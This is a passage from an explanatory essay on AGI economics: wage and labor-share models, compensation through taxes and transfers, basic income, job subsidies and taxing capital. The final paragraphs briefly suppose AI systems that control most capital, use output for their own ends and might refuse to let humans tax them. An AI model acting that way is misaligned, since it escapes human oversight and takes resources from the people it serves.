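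The small tasks and the timing were new, and so was a recovery that depends on tasks only people can do. Korinek and Suh also let machines take over research, which raises the productivity of both labor and capital and can restart wage growth after a collapse. They thought fixed factors would probably limit this growth eventually, but did not model the two effects together.

The 2017 and 2024 models give different long-run results for wages because they treat capital differently. In the simplest version of the 2017 model, the wage recovers once capital has caught up with the machines, whereas in the AGI scenarios it never does. Capital in the 2017 model meant buildings and equipment that human and machine workers both needed, so more of it made each worker more productive. The 2024 model includes the machines that do the work in capital. Before AGI, labor earns a premium because capital cannot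 do all the tasks. After AGI, output is 0.5 × (K + L), so one more worker adds 0.5 however much capital there is.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) was more optimistic about wages but reached a similar conclusion about the labor share. He distinguished *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and live performance are probably supplementary. As computing power grows, machines take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

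In Restrepo's model, a worker then earns at most the value of the computing power a machine would need to do the same work. That value stays above zero because computing power has other uses, much like the $500 machine in the cooking example. But it stops growing while output continues to grow, so labor's share of income goes to zero. He cited estimates that all human brains together perform very roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ operations a second, and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴.

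This matters for nostalgic jobs. Restrepo assumed that enough computing power can make up for any missing "human touch", and asked whether parents would refuse a better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked that touch. Under this assumption, human-only work can survive, but its pay has a ceiling. The ceiling would disappear if some customers wanted a human and no machine service could make up for the lack of one. Restrepo's medical example is persuasive, but the same reasoning is much less persuasive for a wedding or a football match.

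Restrepo also argued that total wages after AGI must be at least as high as before. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people used to, they would earn what they did before AGI. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so their wages with AGI must be at least as high.

That proof holds only if workers can produce without any other scarce input. Korinek and Suh's workers need capital, and its price has risen. If they set up such a zone with the original technology, they would rent capital at 0.50 a unit instead of 0.16, and each would be left with 0.50, the same as outside. Restrepo acknowledged that the argument fails when other finite resources matter, but added that people's combined income from work and those resources would still rise. The two papers therefore disagree more about what workers need in order to produce than about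 AGI.

Korinek and Suh also differ from Restrepo on the transition. In Korinek and Suh's main model, machines take over a task as soon as they can. Restrepo found that wages can then drop suddenly, and that they must drop when machines learn the last task a group of workers had to itself. If computing power is the scarcer resource, firms automate later and total wages rise throughout, though individual groups still lose ground for a time while machines take over some of their tasks.

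Korinek's later work fits the idea of a race. In the extreme scenario that he and his colleagues published in 2026, the average wage of people with jobs is 9.7 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. It is 9.2 percent lower if investors respond much less readily to higher returns, and 30 percent higher if capital is available without limit at its usual return. Automated research also plays a much smaller role in the 2026 model, adding less than 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back. Korinek and his colleagues called this a likely lower bound. They attached no probabilities to their scenarios and stopped at 2030, largely because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

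## How should income and work be shared if wages fall?

When machines lower wages but raise output, other people gain enough to compensate workers. Korinek and Stiglitz based their case for compensation on an argument about insurance.

### Insurance that nobody could buy

Suppose people could insure against new technology before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators. Half will end up with an income of 100 and half with 20, for an average of 60. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar matters less to the rich, each person would prefer any guaranteed income above about 45 to this gamble. They would all agree in advance that the lucky half should pay the unlucky half, even if running the scheme used up a fifth of total income.

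Korinek and Stiglitz argued that innovation would benefit everybody if there were a market for insurance against its harms, because the winners would have contracted to compensate the losers. No such market exists, for several reasons. Workers or their ancestors would have had to buy the insurance before anyone thought AI likely, since today's premium would already reflect the danger. It is also hard to write a contract about something not yet invented. The natural sellers are entrepreneurs, who know more about coming technology than the buyers do. They would also have little reason to innovate if they had signed away all their gains.

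Taxes and transfers can replace part of this missing market. A government that compensates workers is then supplying something an ideal market would have provided, so compensation does not always interfere with efficiency. This does not settle how much to pay, because full compensation could weaken innovators' incentives just as full insurance would. Korinek and Stiglitz thought there was plenty of room to tax the largest returns without weakening incentives much. They doubted that Bill Gates would have behaved very differently if he had known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

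### When everyone can gain

If transfers cost nothing and markets otherwise work well, any advance that raises output can benefit every group. Even moderately wasteful transfers can be enough to compensate those who lose. In the earlier example with 300 machines, workers lost 25 and owners of ordinary capital gained 50. A government that wasted half of what it collected could still tax away the 50 and give workers back their 25. Owners of ordinary capital would be where they started, and machine owners would keep their 75. Much more waste, or a much smaller gain, could make full compensation impossible.

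When markets fail, even costless transfers may not ensure that everyone gains from innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz cited earlier work showing that free trade can leave everyone worse off when people cannot insure against risk, and noted that cheaper transport could do the same. They added that an innovation can be profitable without being socially valuable, as in some high-frequency trading. In such cases the government has to correct the market failure or influence which technologies firms develop. They did not think most AI innovations were of this kind.

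Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that workers might also oppose a technology that left them no worse off, unless they received a share of its gains. They pointed to experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People in these experiments often reject splits they consider unfair.

### Windfalls, land and patents

A tax on windfalls need not discourage production. The owner of an existing factory built it for the return expected at the time, so taxing an unexpected gain does not undo that decision. The argument is stronger for land because nobody produces it. In the earlier example, where capital and total labor grew eightfold on fixed land, the combined pay of the original 100 workers fell by about 17 while total rent rose by 100. A tax that took a sixth of the increase in rent would have covered the workers'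 whole loss without reducing the amount of land.

The difficulty with taxing capital is distinguishing old capital from new. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged that their result requires the government to tax equipment installed before the windfall but not equipment installed afterwards. Taxing both would discourage the investment that helps wages recover. Even if the first tax is unexpected, investors may then anticipate another.

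If direct transfers are not available, the fallback is to change patents and capital taxes together. A shorter patent brings an invention into the public domain sooner, which lowers prices for consumers, but it also reduces the reward for inventing. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, longer patents lead to more machine labor and lower wages. A worker's income is

I = w + τK(τ)

where w is the wage, τ is the tax on each unit of capital, and K(τ) is the amount of capital that investors supply at that tax. With 100 units of capital, a tax of 0.10 raises 10. If the tax drives away 20 units, it raises only 8. The government can therefore allow some patent protection and compensate workers through the tax, provided that investors do not respond too strongly. Workers generally do best with some innovation and a share of its proceeds. Patents may matter less for a firm whose product everyone already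 uses, since it can stay dominant after they expire. In that case, Korinek and Stiglitz would tax its monopoly profits.

### Who should keep working

Korinek and Juelfs started from a single person who values consumption and free time. Take one version of their model, with well-being equal to

ln(c − 10) + ln(1 − ℓ)

Here c is consumption, 10 is the subsistence cost, and ℓ is the share of time worked. Suppose the person has 30 of non-labor income, such as dividends or a benefit. Before they start working, a unit of free time is worth 1 in utility, and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/(30 − 10), or 1/20. The *reservation wage*, below which the person prefers not to work, is therefore 20.

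Someone who could earn 15 by working all the time does not work. For someone who could earn 40, the best choice satisfies 40/(40ℓ + 20) = 1/(1 − ℓ), which gives ℓ = 1/4. That person works a quarter of the time and consumes 30.

The planner decides for everyone at once and gives each person's well-being equal weight. The table applies this to an economy of just these two people.

| Situation | Person who could earn 15 | Person who could earn 40 |
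|---|---|---|
| No other income, own choice | Works 83% of the time, consumes 12.5 | Works 63%, consumes 25 |
| 30 each from machines, own choice | Does not work, consumes 30 | Works 25%, consumes 40 |
| 30 each from machines, planner's choice | Does not work, consumes 36.7 | Works 33%, consumes 36.7 |
| 50 each from machines, either way | Does not work, consumes 50 | Does not work, consumes 50 |

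In the first row, the less productive person works more because survival depends on it. The planner instead lets the least productive stop working first, because society loses the least output for each hour they don't work. The planner also equalizes consumption, because moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one always raises total well-being. Once machines produce enough, everyone stops working.

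In the third row, the more productive person is worse off than the other and would do better by pretending to be able to earn only 15. The planner can ignore this incentive because Korinek and Juelfs assumed that it knows what everyone can do and can assign work accordingly. A real government mostly sees what people earn, so it has to let productive people keep part of what they produce. This problem matters less as output comes to depend less on human effort. It matters most during the transition, when governments still need many people to work.

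The case for equal consumption also depends on the utilitarian premise. Someone who thinks people deserve what they produce could reject the planner's choice even if it maximizes total well-being. Korinek and Juelfs replied that Americans near the top consume about four times as much as those near the bottom, and that under a common assumption about the value of money, a planner would choose this gap only if it cared 16 times as much about the people near the top. But this calculation again leaves out incentives. A government that cared equally about everyone might accept some inequality to keep people working and investing.

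### Meaning and job subsidies

Work provides structure, purpose and company as well as income, and the two papers draw different conclusions from this. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that if workers get meaning from their jobs, subsidizing jobs is better than giving people money.

Korinek and Juelfs argue that a work subsidy is justified only if work also benefits others or if people misjudge what it does for them. Enjoyment of work is not enough, because people who enjoy their work can keep doing it with a guaranteed income, even for very low pay. In their model, the planner would want them to, and some people value work so much that they should never stop, however little they produce.

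Suppose an hour of work gives someone company and structure worth $10, but she thinks they are worth $4. Her presence also benefits her colleagues by $3. The right subsidy is $9 an hour, which is the $6 she overlooks plus the $3 that goes to others. If she judged her own benefit correctly, the right subsidy would be $3. The right policy can also be a tax, for example if people work long hours to outdo each other in status or wrongly believe that more work will make them happy.

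The 2022 argument seems better as long as anyone willing to accept low pay can find a job. In the 2017 account of unemployment, some of these people cannot, because employers keep wages above the level at which everyone finds work. Someone who would gladly work for the companionship and routine might then find no opening, and a hiring subsidy could help. The 2022 planner model leaves out this kind of unemployment.

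Both papers mention retirement as evidence that people can find meaning outside work. Korinek and Juelfs reported that losing a job damages health, family life and children's education, whereas retirement on average makes people happier. They concluded that social customs matter and that a society without work would need new ones. That is plausible, but retirees are older and have usually had a career, so their experience may be weak evidence about a 25-year-old who never has one. Korinek was more confident when he told Pethokoukis that work as a source of meaning is "largely a social construct" that arose because people had to work to survive.

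### A basic income that starts small

In 2022, Korinek and Juelfs thought that existing benefits targeted the poor more efficiently than a universal basic income (UBI) would. But they wanted governments to start a small UBI early and index it to the non-labor part of national income. If output is 100 and workers receive 60, a UBI set at 5 percent of the remaining 40 pays out 2. If output then rises to 150 while workers' pay falls to 54, the payout rises to 4.8 without a new law. But profits often fall sharply in recessions, so a strictly indexed payment could shrink just when more people needed it.

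The case for paying everyone gets stronger as labor loses value, because most people would then need support and tax offices find capital income harder to measure than wages. Paying everyone also avoids the stigma of a means test.

Korinek and Juelfs opposed a work condition, as they did most job subsidies, because people disagree about which work benefits society and there may be better ways to provide those benefits than making people work. They did not count it as a loss of efficiency if someone quit a job after receiving a UBI, because that person had only been working out of financial need. The taxes that pay for the UBI can still discourage useful activity.

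They expected those who kept working to get better conditions as well as higher wages. Wages rise less when workers quit if machines do the same work. In the earlier example without machines, the wage would rise by about 12 percent if 20 of the 100 workers quit. With 300 machines, it would rise by less than 3 percent.

Korinek and Juelfs's cost figures date from 2022. Paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue. Paying $100 a year to each of the world's 7.9 billion people would have cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. They included the worldwide version because a planner who gives everyone equal weight has no reason to limit payments to one country. They acknowledged that no institution could collect or distribute the money.

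Four years later, part of the AI industry was considering similar ideas. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax to fund a UBI if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Amodei also proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. These could ease a transition but would conflict with the planner's long-run advice to let unproductive work end.

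### Objections about cost, incentives and power

Charoenwong, discussing the 2022 paper, objected that several of its policy conclusions hold "by power of assumption". If machines are much better at everything, a wage subsidy is bound to look pointless and taxes have to come from something other than labor. The objection is fair, although Korinek and Juelfs presented their analysis as conditional. Charoenwong also doubted that a utilitarian view was appropriate and found it a little strange that the less productive end up happier.

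His question about who owns the robots is harder to answer. The single-person model takes non-labor income as given. In reality, that income depends on who invests, and investors may not fund robots that they expect the government to tax heavily. Charoenwong pointed out that the model is static, so it leaves out capital accumulation and incentives to develop or adopt technology. He also found no account of how such policies would pass politically. He still considered the thought experiments a good benchmark.

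Other critics think the problem needs a smaller remedy. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok (2026) argued that fast growth could keep total labor income from falling even as labor's share shrinks. If the economy grew 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent for ten years, the share could drop from 60 to about 28 percent before workers as a whole lost anything. This is a useful check on the size of the transfers, but no amount of growth can protect labor income if the labor share falls to zero fast enough.

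Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argued that societies already know how to support people who do not work, and that productive technology makes this easier. Children, pensioners and full-time carers depend on such support. This is a good reason to doubt that a post-work society needs wholly new institutions, although most existing programs rely on taxes from a working population.

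A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, favored a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and pays less as earnings rise. This can differ little from a UBI. If a $10,000 payment shrinks by 25 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $20,000 receives a net $5,000. The same person would also gain a net $5,000 from a $10,000 UBI financed by a 25 percent tax on earnings.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) suspected that a large, permanent UBI would do little to help societies adjust in a healthy way. He preferred to subsidize work, including work that pays little today but gives people meaning. He called this an intuition and conceded that nobody may know the full effects of a large UBI until a country tries one.

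Political power may be the most serious obstacle to redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz warned that innovators could use their growing wealth to resist it, and that they would have less reason to support public education once machines could replace educated workers. People whose labor nobody needs also cannot gain much by going on strike. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek thought that a "small sliver" of the rapidly growing output could compensate workers, but expected significant political difficulties. Redistribution between countries would be even harder because governments have no established global system for it.

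### Taxes when labor income shrinks

The 2022 paper covered taxation only briefly, recommending taxes on land, on pollution and on whatever gains most from new technology. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, treated it in detail. In their model, the most that a government can raise from labor taxes, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output with a labor share of 60 percent, but only 18 percent with a labor share of 20 percent. American taxes of all kinds come to about 25 percent of output.

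Korinek and Lockwood would therefore shift taxation toward consumption while people are still the main consumers. A constant 25 percent tax on spending has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth. It taxes existing wealth when people spend it but does not tax the return on new saving. Governments would no longer have to separate old capital from new, a requirement that was the weakness of the 2017 windfall tax. People could still evade the tax, or avoid it by doing more for themselves at home. If these problems kept consumption taxes low, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on ordinary capital income as a second-best way to redistribute.

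The same reasoning applies to robots. A tax on a household's robot cleaning service is a consumption tax, while a tax on a factory's robots discourages investment. Taxes on land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits become more valuable as labor income shrinks, if officials can identify those gains.

Korinek and Lockwood also suggested that governments or citizens acquire shares in AI companies before wages fall. The shares earn little if AI falls short of expectations, but if it transforms the economy, they pay out when workers need the money. Owning them comes closer than any tax to the insurance that workers could not buy for themselves. It also partly answers Charoenwong's question about who owns the robots.

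Korinek and Lockwood's last scenario again assumes that AI systems control most capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would miss that output, so the government would have to tax the capital. They compared this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. With a different assumption about how willing people are to shift consumption over time, the best tax rate rises to about 11 percent.

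Weinzierl was less worried about taxing capital while humans remain in charge, because most countries already do it and such taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate. If humans are not in charge, he did not see why the AI systems would let anyone tax them.
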